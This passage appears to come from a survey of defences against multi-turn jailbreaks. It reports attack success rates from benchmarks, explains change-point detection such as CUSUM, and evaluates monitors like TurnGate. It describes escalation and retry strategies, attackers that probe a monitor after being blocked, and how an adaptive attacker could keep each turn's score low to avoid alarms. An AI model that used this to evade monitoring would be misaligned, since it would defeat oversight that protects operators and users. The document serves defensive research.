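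The two explanations call for different detectors. If the early turns make the later ones work, a detector should look for a change in the session, such as a move from general questions toward the forbidden goal. If the attacker is mostly trying again, counting repeated attempts makes more sense, as in the rule that ended Gandalf sessions after a set number of flags. A change detector could easily miss a player who keeps rewording the request for the password, while a counter would miss an attacker whose requests never look like attempts.

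### Limits on messages and stricter judges

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested how much five multi-turn attacks depend on their budget. They used 159 harmful requests and first allowed each attack its original settings, up to 50 messages. They then allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they tried a stricter definition of success, under which three automated judges all had to agree. These are the results on GPT-4o:

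| Attack | Up to 50 messages | Up to 10 messages | Up to 10 messages, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half under the tighter budget, which suggests that much of its success came from starting over with new approaches. Crescendo's success rate did not fall. Its gradual escalation seems to work within a short conversation, so a detector would have only a few turns to identify it.

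Foot-in-the-door did well with ten messages but succeeded far less often when all three judges had to agree. This weakens the escalation experiment in *SoK*, which used the same attack and relied on one judge. That judge was not the one usually used with the attack, and a stricter standard would presumably lower the success rate for retries too. Still, escalation's advantage over retries may be smaller than *SoK* reports.

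Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks to see which parts mattered. The part that writes the attacker's messages accounted for most of the variation in results. The two strongest versions of this part, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message based on the conversation so far, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be why they did better. If so, the attacker is using information from the replies, although the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

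They then ran Crescendo repeatedly with one fixed strategy, relying on randomness to vary the conversations, and compared it with X-Teaming, which used a new strategy for each run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly and ended at about the same rate. An attacker can therefore get a lot of variety from repeating one strategy. But each run was a whole conversation, and the benchmark never tests single prompts with the same number of tries. The results show that allowing more tries inflates the success rates of some attacks, but they don't settle whether a conversation is more than a series of tries.

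### When models fail

Timing offers another way to compare the explanations. The hazard at a turn is the chance that the model fails at that turn, given that it hasn't failed before. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard at turn *t*, the chance of getting through *t* turns without a failure is

(1 − *h*(1)) · (1 − *h*(2)) · … · (1 − *h*(*t*))

Suppose one attack has a hazard (the chance of succeeding at a turn if it hasn't already succeeded) of 10% at each of ten turns. Another has a hazard of 1% for seven turns, while the attacker prepares, and 30% for the last three. Their overall success rates are almost the same, at 65% and 68% of sessions, even though only the second attack has a shift. Real data are harder to interpret because the easiest requests succeed first and drop out, so the average hazard can fall over time even if each request's hazard stays constant.

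#### Abrupt and gradual change

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measured the hazard of wrong answers, not harmful ones. They asked nine models academic questions and followed each correct answer with up to eight messages that pressed the model to change it, for example by appealing to emotion or expert opinion. A conversation failed when the model first gave an answer inconsistent with its original.

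To measure how much the user's messages changed, Li and colleagues converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Abrupt drift is the distance between one user message and the next, and cumulative drift is the sum of those distances so far. More abrupt drift went with a much higher hazard. For GPT-4o, each additional unit was associated with a hazard about 4.7 times as high. Cumulative drift appeared to protect the models. In one set of estimates, it was associated with 1.4 to 2.6 times as many turns before failure.

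Li and colleagues conclude that the speed of change matters more than the total distance, and that models adapt to gradual change. The second claim is doubtful because, elsewhere in the paper, the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, while low-risk conversations lasted 7.8 or more. The two results may differ because the statistical models account for abrupt drift and the simple grouping doesn't. Cumulative drift also only grows as a conversation continues, so longer conversations will tend to have more of it, regardless of why they lasted.

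The finding on abrupt drift may not carry over to jailbreaks. The pressing messages followed eight fixed patterns, so the drift may partly reflect which pattern came next. In the *SoK* experiment, random order, which also involves sudden changes, made attacks on the Vicuna models far less successful. A sudden change might make a model more likely both to abandon a correct answer and to refuse a harmful request. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that a turn's effect depends on its position, so the same message can help an attack at one stage and derail it at another.

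Li and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Of 140 test conversations, 88 failed, and the monitor gave a warning before the failure in 76% of those, with a median lead of two turns. It also raised an alarm in 19% of the 52 that didn't fail. A simple threshold on drift gave a warning before 62% of the failures and raised an alarm in 32% of the conversations that didn't fail. A running estimate of risk can thus give some warning without anyone deciding where a shift occurred. Every test conversation put the model under pressure, however, so the 19% isn't a false positive rate for ordinary users.

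#### Time to the first jailbreak

In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply the same mathematics to harmful tasks, but they measure time in strategies tried rather than turns. Their automated attacker worked on 44 harmful scenarios, each in four wordings, against AI agents that can use tools. It could try up to ten strategies for each wording, with up to ten turns for each strategy. For each number of strategies tried, the researchers estimated the share of cases in which at least one had succeeded. Adding up those shares gives a single score, which is higher when successes come earlier.

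They also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed, from 0 to 100. For an agent running on Qwen3-Next, the average was 35.1 with a single prompt, 67.8 with up to five strategies and 72.7 with up to ten. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 16.0, 28.0 and 32.3. The second five strategies added much less than the first five for both models, as expected from the curve with a ceiling. For Gemini 3 Flash, the averages were 45.9, 47.6 and 50.9, so the second five added more than the first.

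The multi-turn scores count the best result over all strategies, so they benefit from the extra tries. X-Teaming, which was designed for chatbots, had five strategies and access to the same tools, but it scored below single prompts on all five models and reached only 2.2 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra tries evidently weren't enough without a plan suited to agents.

Whether turns are counted per conversation or across the whole attack also matters for a defender. An attacker who tries all ten strategies may use a hundred turns, but each strategy has its own conversation history. If each one runs in a separate session, a monitor limited to a single session covers ten turns at most and can't count earlier failed strategies.

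## The statistics of finding a change point in a session

Statistical change detection began in factories. An inspector measures items one by one and wants to know as soon as possible that a machine has gone wrong, without stopping production needlessly. A monitor that scores every turn of a conversation has much the same problem, but with far fewer measurements.

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes a problem in which the scores follow one probability distribution, *f*₀, before an unknown turn and another, *f*₁, from that turn on. The detector receives the scores one at a time and decides after each one whether to raise an alarm. An alarm before the change is false. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay between the change and its detection.

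The oldest rule, Shewhart's control chart, compares each measurement with a fixed limit and ignores the earlier ones, as a single-turn guardrail does. Averaging all the scores so far includes the earlier turns, but Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that an average settles at the typical score per turn, so twenty suspicious turns in a row rate no higher than one.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

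In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up instead. His method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), starts from the log-likelihood ratio of each score:

*l*(*t*) = log( *f*₁(*x*(*t*)) / *f*₀(*x*(*t*)) )

Here *x*(*t*) is the score at turn *t*. The ratio is positive if the score is more typical of turns after the change, and negative if it is more typical of turns before it.

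Suppose we suspect that the change happened at turn *k*. The scores before *k* are equally likely whether or not we are right, so they cancel out, and the evidence for our suspicion is the sum of *l* from turn *k* to the present. We don't know *k*, so we try every possible starting turn and keep the largest sum. That sum either continues the best sum from the previous turn or, if the previous one had fallen below zero, starts again from nothing. The whole search therefore reduces to one line:

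*G*(*t*) = max(0, *G*(*t* − 1) + *l*(*t*)), with *G*(0) = 0

The detector raises an alarm when *G* reaches a threshold *h*.

This works only if *l* is negative on average before the change, which is always the case with the true ratio. The average is then minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *f*₀ from *f*₁, a measure of how different two distributions are. After the change, the average becomes positive. The sum therefore keeps falling back to zero in a harmless session and climbs once a session has changed.

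An improvised score can cause false alarms. If a team simply adds up moderation scores that run from 0 to 1, a harmless conversation that scores 0.1 per turn will reach a threshold of 4.6 at turn 46 just by continuing. Subtracting the harmless average from each score, as Yan and colleagues do in SafeDream, removes this steady rise but doesn't make the total tend to fall during harmless turns. The average time to a false alarm then grows roughly with the square of the threshold, whereas it would grow exponentially if the total tended to fall. The standard fix is to subtract the midpoint between the average scores before and after the change.

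### The discount-code session, turn by turn

Suppose the shop's monitor scores how strongly each turn concerns the staff code. On ordinary turns the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and after the change the mean is 2. The log-likelihood ratio is then *l* = 2*x* − 2, which is negative for any score below the midpoint of 1. With invented scores for the first eight turns and a threshold of 4.6, CUSUM gives:

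| Turn | Score *x* | *l* = 2*x* − 2 | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.2 (alarm) |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

The alarm comes at turn 7, one turn before the user knows enough to work out the code. A control chart with a limit of 2.33, which flags 1% of ordinary turns, would narrowly miss turn 6 and raise its alarm at turn 8.

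The alarm at turn 7 doesn't mean that the change happened at turn 7. To locate it, we compare the sums that end at turn 7:

| If the change came at turn | Sum of *l* up to turn 7 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.0 |

The largest sum starts at turn 5, the first pivoting turn, so the detection delay is two turns. A shortcut is to take the turn after *G* was last at zero. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule within single prompts to estimate the token where ordinary text changes to an adversarial ending.

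The turn at which the shift happened is less certain than it may appear from the table. The scores are only about five times as likely if the change came at turn 5 as if it came at turn 6. If turn 5 had scored 0.9 instead of 1.8, CUSUM would have placed the change at turn 6 and raised the alarm at turn 8. An investigator who has the full transcript doesn't need to rely on this estimate.

### What the theory guarantees

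The threshold of 4.6 guarantees an average of at least *e*^4.6, or about 100, harmless turns before a false alarm. The proof uses a related total, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting turn instead of keeping only the largest:

*R*(*t*) = (1 + *R*(*t* − 1)) · *e*^*l*(*t*)

Before the change, the likelihood ratio *e*^*l* averages 1, although its logarithm averages less than zero. *R* therefore grows by 1 per turn on average, and it takes at least *e*^*h* turns on average to reach *e*^*h*. CUSUM raises its alarm when the largest term in *R* reaches *e*^*h*. Since all the terms are positive, the largest can't exceed their sum, so CUSUM can't raise its alarm before *R* reaches *e*^*h*.

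In 1971 Gary Lorden asked how quickly any rule could react under such a limit on false alarms. He measured delay pessimistically, by assuming the worst possible change point and the worst possible scores before it. If false alarms must be at least γ turns apart on average, the delay is at least about

log γ / *D*

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of *f*₁ from *f*₀. Each turn after the change supplies *D* units of evidence on average, and the detector needs log γ units before it can safely raise an alarm. As Veeravalli and Banerjee recount, Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this bound as false alarms become very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule does better than CUSUM on Lorden's measure, however rare false alarms have to be.

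Both results assume that the scores are independent and that we know their distributions before and after the change. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) stresses that the results apply only to the exact log-likelihood ratio, and that any substitute adds delay. A team that runs CUSUM on a classifier's risk score therefore can't rely on these results to claim that its detector is optimal.

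### Why short sessions are hard

For normally distributed scores with variance 1, the divergence is half the square of the shift in the mean, so it is 2 for a shift of 2 and 0.5 for a shift of 1. Dividing the threshold *h* by the divergence gives a rough number of turns from the change to the alarm. The chance of a false alarm in a harmless session of *n* turns is at most *n* · *e*^(−*h*).

| Threshold *h* | Average turns between false alarms, at least | Harmless ten-turn sessions flagged, at most | Turns needed, shift of 2 | Turns needed, shift of 1 |
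|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| 9.2 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 4.6 | 18.4 |

At a rate of one false alarm every 100 turns, about one in ten sessions of ten turns would be falsely flagged. To falsely flag at most 1% of these sessions, the shop would have to raise its threshold to 6.9, which moves the alarm in the example to turn 8. With a shift of 1 and a change at turn 5, the user would usually have the receipt before the alarm came, even at the lowest threshold.

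The guarantee is conservative. If scores were exactly normal and independent, which real scores rarely are, a standard approximation puts the average time to a false alarm closer to 500 turns at the lowest threshold. About 2% of harmless ten-turn sessions would then trigger a false alarm.

Classical methods are slow to detect changes in Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations. In one, the mean shifts by 0.1 after 500 observations, and the detector needs about 500 more to detect the shift. In another, the mean shifts by 1. The best possible rule for that setting takes 6.9 observations on average if 12% of its alarms may come too early, and 13.9 if only 0.6% may. An engineer monitoring a machine can often accept such delays, but a nine-turn conversation would end before the alarm.

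Teams also get more false alarms than they planned for when they set the false alarm rate for a single test and then test repeatedly. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a common test for changes in the scores of a language model that grades other models' answers. The test had a 5% error rate, but when Li repeated it with each new observation, as companies do in practice, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A chat monitor that runs a 5% test after every turn has the same problem on a smaller scale.

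### Bayesian methods and named phases

Bayesian methods give the probability that a change has happened, which CUSUM's running total does not, but they need an assumption about how often changes occur.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep track of the run length, which is the time since the last change. Their method gives every possible run length *r* a weight *w* and updates the weights after each score. If the run continues, its new weight is

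*w*(*t*, *r* + 1) = *w*(*t* − 1, *r*) · (1 − *H*) · *f*(*x*(*t*) | the last *r* scores)

where *H* is the assumed chance of a change at any turn. The run length of zero receives the remaining share, *H*, of every run. Dividing each weight by the total turns them into probabilities. The method can learn what is normal within a run from the scores in that run, so nobody has to say in advance what an attack looks like. But it then reacts to any change, including a customer who stops asking about shoes and starts asking about a refund. It also knows very little about a new run until several turns have passed.

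A hidden Markov model instead assumes that each turn belongs to one of several named phases, such as probing, pivoting and exploitation. Each phase has its own distribution of scores, and each pair of phases has a probability of moving from one to the other. The weight of phase *j* after turn *t* is

*a*(*t*, *j*) = *f*(*x*(*t*) | phase *j*) · Σ over *i* of *a*(*t* − 1, *i*) · P(*i* → *j*)

Unlike a method that assumes a single change, such a model can represent an attacker who returns to probing after a failed attempt. But estimating all these probabilities requires sessions with labelled phases, which Kulkarni found to be scarce.

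The simplest version has two phases, and a session can't return to the first. The statistician Albert Shiryaev showed in the 1960s that raising an alarm when the probability of the second phase passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm, provided the chance of a change at each turn is constant and known. With the scores from the example and a 10% chance of a change at each turn, the probability is 41% after turn 5, 92% after turn 6 and 97% after turn 7. If the chance is 0.1% instead, which is probably more realistic for a shop, the same scores give only 21% after turn 7 and 87% after turn 8. CUSUM doesn't require choosing this number, but the shop still has to deal with the uncertainty when it sets the threshold.

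No published work seems to apply either Bayesian online detection or a hidden Markov model with named phases to attack sessions against language models. The closest uses address other problems. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses a Bayesian method to find single tokens where a generated text abruptly changes course. *Efficacy of Statistical and Artificial Intelligence-based False Information Cyberattack Detection Models* (2021) applies Adams and MacKay's method to attacks on connected vehicles.

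### Turns that depend on each other

Scores, like the flags in the Gandalf rule, are unlikely to be independent from turn to turn. Suppose a new employee asks three questions in a row about staff prices, and each scores 2. CUSUM adds 2 each time, counting one unusual topic as three pieces of evidence, and raises an alarm on the third question. If the scores were independent, a harmless user would produce three scores that high in a row about once in 85,000 tries. But if all three come from a single line of questioning, the chance is closer to that of one such score, about 1 in 44.

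Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring should allow from the start for users choosing their messages in response to earlier replies. The monitor should therefore look for a change in how each score depends on the conversation so far. Xie also expects that behaviour may keep changing after the change point. The paper is a position piece without experiments. It is mainly about deployed systems whose behaviour shifts, for example after a model update, but the argument applies just as well to one conversation.

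In theory, the detector only has to replace *f*(*x*) with the distribution of *x* given everything before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that a version of CUSUM for dependent data is still nearly optimal when false alarms are very rare. But this conditional distribution is hard to estimate for free-form conversation. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives false-alarm guarantees for one kind of dependent data, a process that switches between just two states.

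### Changes that come gradually

CUSUM is designed to detect a jump, but many attacks escalate step by step, and Yan and colleagues describe risk in an attack as a rising trend. Suppose the scores in the shop's session rise by 0.25 per turn, from 0 at turn 1 to 2 at turn 9. The running total stays at zero until turn 5 and reaches the threshold only at turn 9, when the assistant prints the code. Tuning the ratio to a smaller shift of 1 doesn't help here, because that alarm also comes at turn 9.

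The original calculation also places the change at turn 5 or 6, although nothing special happened at either. A change-point method that assumes a jump will return a turn even if there was no jump. This matters for the *SoK* experiments, in which an even pace of escalation worked best for the attacker. To find out whether a session had a distinct shift at all, an investigator should compare how well a jump and a steady trend fit the session.

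### Shifts nobody has described in advance

Computing the ratio *l* requires assuming a distribution for the scores after the change. If the shop expects a shift of 2 and the real shift is 1, the ratio 2*x* − 2 averages zero after the change, and CUSUM reaches its threshold only through random variation in the scores.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed a family of methods that control false alarms without assuming a particular shape for the distributions. An e-detector is a running total that can't be negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping point is no more than the expected number of turns up to that point. Raising the alarm when the total reaches 100 therefore guarantees an average of at least 100 turns between false alarms. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is an e-detector. One can also average several e-detectors, each tuned to a different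 shift. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the average is itself an e-detector, so the same guarantee holds.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, go further and let the monitor learn what to look for. Before each new item, the monitor bets on a feature that it expects to become more common, using only the earlier items. The payoff is the feature's value on the new item minus its average over a calibration set of normal items. If nothing has changed, payoffs average about zero and no betting strategy can expect to win. The total follows

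*M*(*t*) = (1 + *M*(*t* − 1)) · (1 + λ · payoff)

where λ is the size of the bet. In their tests, 30 calibration items were enough to control false alarms.

In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest of the learning monitors had a language model suggest yes-or-no questions about the reviews and soon found the right one. A fixed monitor given a description of the true change was slow, apparently because a short text is a poor guide to where such reviews lie in the numerical representation. A detector that compares each turn with a written description of an attack could have the same weakness.

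The method has drawbacks for a single conversation. It assumes independent items, and Zhou and colleagues tested it on reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes, not on attacks. The guarantee also requires bets so small that no single item can more than double the stake. Starting from zero, the total can reach at most 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 after each of the first six turns, so it needs six turns to pass 100 even if every turn looks as unlike normal traffic as possible. The discount-code session would end before a monitor that started from zero at turn 5 could raise an alarm. A company could more easily use such a monitor on its whole stream of conversations.

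Li points out that when a language model supplies the scores, an update to that model can look exactly like a change in what it is scoring. Li's remedy is to have the model regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled examples. If those scores move, the model has changed. A company that scores its chats with a language model would need a similar check, since an update that slightly raised every harmless score could remove the downward pull that keeps CUSUM at zero.

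### An opponent who adapts

Lorden's pessimistic measure covers part of this problem. Moustakides showed in *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) that it corresponds to a change whose timing may depend on everything observed so far. The measure therefore already allows for an attacker who waits for the best moment to shift.

But the theory assumes that the attacker chooses only when the change happens, and that the scores follow *f*₁ afterwards. A real attacker also chooses the words, and therefore the scores. In the shop's session, any turn that scores below 1 lowers the running total, so an attacker who could make progress using only such turns would never trigger an alarm. The shop could tune its ratio to smaller shifts, but it would then need more turns to tell them from ordinary behaviour. Singh (2026) found in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under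 Adaptive Adversaries* that monitoring for many possible shifts reduced but did not end violations by an opponent who knew the monitor's rule, and that a test built for one fixed shift can be much weaker.

### How far a real monitor falls short of the bound

The clearest comparison between Lorden's bound and a working monitor for language models comes from hallucination detection. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured the delay, in tokens, from the first hallucinated token to the alarm. The test set had 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Itkin estimated the divergence at 3.5 per token, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's bound on the delay is log 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

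| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector took about nine times as long as the bound allows and caught the fewest onsets. Averaging the delay over only the caught onsets favours a detector that misses the difficult ones. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Comparing attack detectors by their average lead can introduce the same bias if missed attacks are left out.

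About two-thirds of the improvement from the slowest detector to the fastest came from a better way of scoring each token, and about a quarter came from adding up the scores over time with CUSUM. A team with a poor scoring method would therefore gain more by improving that method than by refining how it adds up the scores.

Itkin attributes much of the remaining gap to the score, which provided only 0.78 units of evidence per token out of the estimated 3.5. Recalibrating the score made no difference. The scores were also strongly correlated from one token to the next, and the theory predicted the delay poorly as a result. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, while the formula for independent scores predicted 5.9 and the standard correction for correlated scores predicted about 126. For short, correlated sequences, such formulas indicate the order of magnitude at best.

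Attacks could well be harder to detect than hallucinations, because attackers can try to avoid detection. But a turn contains much more text than a token, so it may carry more evidence. We can't infer from the 1.3-token bound how many turns an attack detector needs.

### Five detectors on long dialogues

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested CUSUM and four other standard detectors on a loss of accuracy. Three models were given 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track things such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within roughly twenty turns, even in dialogues where the questions never became harder. The decline began at the first turn, so the detectors had no normal period to compare against.

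To test the detectors more fairly, Şenol replaced the conversation history with a correct summary, which kept accuracy high, and then made the questions harder or easier at scheduled turns. CUSUM, run on accuracy averaged over 20 turns, detected 6 of 18 scheduled changes within 33 turns on one model and 1 of 18 on another. The averaging was part of the problem because it prevented alarms before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. A version without averaging detected 14 of 18 changes on the first model but raised an alarm in 3 of 12 dialogues where the difficulty never changed.

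A live monitor also can't normally measure accuracy, and the measures that need no answer key did worse. As one model failed, its repeated replies to the same question became more alike, and their internal coherence fell only slightly. A detector based on erratic replies would have missed the failure.

Şenol then simulated how far accuracy had to fall for the detectors to detect the change. With one dialogue, they reached 80% detection within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points, whereas the scheduled changes lowered it by 10 to 30. Pooling six dialogues reduced the smallest detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling eighteen reduced it to 10.

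The numbers don't transfer directly to attacks, because a right-or-wrong answer carries less information than a graded risk score, and an attack may cause a larger shift than these changes did. The lack of a baseline is a problem for attack detection too. In a nine-turn session, the monitor has to estimate normal behaviour from other users, so a harmless customer with unusual interests may look like a changed session from the first turn. Pooling is harder to apply to attacks, because it works when the same change affects many dialogues at the same point, as a model update does. Unrelated customers don't share a change point, and one attacker's sessions help only if the monitor can link them.

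## Detectors that read the conversation

A rule such as CUSUM needs good scores to work well. Most detectors for multi-turn attacks compute their scores from the text of the conversation, but they differ in which parts they use and what they predict. Shen and colleagues built the monitor TurnGate to intervene at one particular turn, whereas most other detectors flag a session once its overall course resembles an attack.

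### Blocking the reply that completes an attack

TurnGate targets the closure turn. At each turn, it reads the assistant's candidate reply with the rest of the conversation before the user receives it. TurnGate then either lets the reply through or replaces it with a refusal and ends the session.

Shen and colleagues define closure with a sufficiency test. Suff(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the conversation up to turn *t*, including the candidate reply, gives a capable person enough information to achieve the goal *g*, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn *c* is the first turn where Suff is 1. Researchers can only use the test to label sessions whose goal they already know. In live use, TurnGate has to decide without being given *g*.

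Closure depends on what the assistant reveals, so the monitor has to read each reply before the user sees it. At turn 8 of the discount-code session, for example, TurnGate should block a draft that contains the word used in the code but allow a vague one. This check delays the reply, because the shop can't display it word by word while the model is still writing it.

The training objective puts a separate price on each kind of mistake. Here *b* is the turn at which the monitor blocks:

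| Session | Monitor's decision | Credit or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never blocks | Credit for an undisturbed session |
| Harmless | Blocks at any turn | Penalty for a false alarm |
| Harmful | Blocks at the closure turn | Credit for a hit |
| Harmful | Blocks later or never | Penalty for a miss |
| Harmful | Blocks too early | Early penalty × (1 − φ) |

The factor φ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the block gets closer to closure. In one version, φ = *b* / *c*, the turn of the block divided by the turn of closure. With closure at turn 8, a block at turn 6 incurs a quarter of the full early penalty, and a block at turn 2 incurs three quarters. A miss carries the same penalty however late the block comes, because the user already has everything they need. Lorden's measure, by contrast, counts each turn of delay.

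A penalty for stopping an attacker too early discourages blocks at a point where a harmless user could have had the same conversation.

### Dialogues with a known closure turn

To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues needed dialogues with a known closure turn. They took 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests about chemistry and cybersecurity from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts. An automated attacker called CKA-Agent tried to get GPT-5.2 to fulfill each harmful request over a conversation. It tried several questions at each point, continued from the most promising reply, and went back to an earlier point when it got stuck. The search stopped as soon as a reply passed the sufficiency test, so the last turn of each harmful dialogue is its closure turn.

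The same agent pursued the harmless requests, which share much of the technical vocabulary of the harmful ones. Each request produced 20 dialogues, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. This matching makes it harder for a monitor to succeed by reacting to alarming words. In one harmless example, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking. Three other monitors blocked this conversation, each at a different turn, while TurnGate let it finish.

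Training started from Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open model, and had two steps. In the first, the model learned from single turns labelled "pass" or "block", with more weight on turns where a mistake would matter more. The second step used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward decisions that earn higher rewards. This step used the recorded dialogues rather than new conversations, and the reward for each decision included a discounted share of the rewards from later turns. A penalty kept the model close to the version from the first step.

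Shen and colleagues kept the requests used for testing separate from those used for training. These are some of their results:

| Monitor | False positive rate | Blocked at closure | Blocked earlier | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a standard guardrail | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
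| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, after the first step | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate, after both steps | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks in time, but only half of those blocks came at the closure turn. The rest came about two turns early on average, when the conversation was less than halfway to closure. The second training step, reinforcement learning, cut misses by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became early blocks, so it improved the monitor's ability to stop attacks more than its ability to find the exact turn.

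Labels for individual turns clearly helped. The model trained on whole-dialogue labels missed few attacks, but it blocked most of them early and also stopped 39% of harmless dialogues. It is less clear from these figures whether reading the reply helps. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks but raised fewer false alarms when it read the replies as well as the user's messages. However, the two versions had different instructions. One judged whether the latest exchange was harmful, and the other judged whether the whole series of requests was leading to harm. A fair test would train TurnGate twice, with and without the candidate reply.

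### Other attackers, models and subjects

The recorded attackers couldn't react to TurnGate, so Shen and colleagues also ran CKA-Agent against it live. After a block, the agent could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. It succeeded on 26% of requests with five probing attempts and on just under 68% with 25. TurnGate still did better than the other defences, the best of which let through about 77% with 25 attempts. But the attacker also learns from each block which route to avoid, so it can probe the monitor itself if the monitor allows unlimited returns.

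Without retraining, TurnGate also lowered attack success when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 as the assistant. It helped less against a different automated attacker. Attack success fell in 10 of 12 categories of harmful requests from three other benchmarks. Malware and hacking was one of the two exceptions, which is surprising because TurnGate was trained partly on cybersecurity.

The change of subject was harder. In these tests, TurnGate trained on one subject and then had to monitor the other:

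| Trained on | Tested on | False positive rate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26.1% | 41.2% |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 20.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 13.7% | 50.3% |

Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, but misses more than doubled in both directions and false alarms on chemistry rose tenfold. Some of what TurnGate learned seems specific to the subject rather than common to attacks in general. A shop protecting discount codes would probably need its own training dialogues.

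### Who decides what is enough

A language model applied the sufficiency test, using a rubric that runs from refusal to full success. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the information was sufficient at the marked turn and insufficient one turn earlier, and the researchers resolved any disagreements. They also cite evidence that different language models judge CKA-Agent's attacks consistently. That consistency is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistake, especially in chemistry, where only a specialist may notice that a procedure is incomplete. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with human experts.

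They acknowledge that the exact turn depends on the judge and on what the attacker already knows. A former employee of the shop might know how it creates its codes and so reach closure before turn 8. The closure turn is therefore an estimate for an assumed attacker, and an error of one turn in the label would change which of TurnGate's blocks count as exact.

Shen and colleagues treat the harmless dialogues as having no closure turn because the original requests were harmless, but nobody tested whether the replies would also suffice for some harmful goal. The conversation about drug trafficking, for example, ends with gaps in border enforcement, which could also interest a smuggler. Some of the false alarms may therefore be more reasonable than they appear from the figures.

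### Rules that add up warning signs

Running a language model on every turn costs time and money. Corll proposes a much cheaper method, Peak + Accumulation, that searches messages for suspicious phrases. Each category of phrase has a weight, such as 0.5 for telling the assistant to switch to another role and 0.3 for claiming that someone has authorised an exception. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to 1. The session's score is

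score = *peak* + 0.45 · *m* + 0.15 · (*k* − 1) + bonuses

where *peak* is the highest score of any turn, *m* is the share of turns with a match, and *k* is the number of different categories matched. If nothing matches, the third term is zero. A steady rise over at least three turns adds 0.2. The filter blocks the session when the score reaches 0.7.

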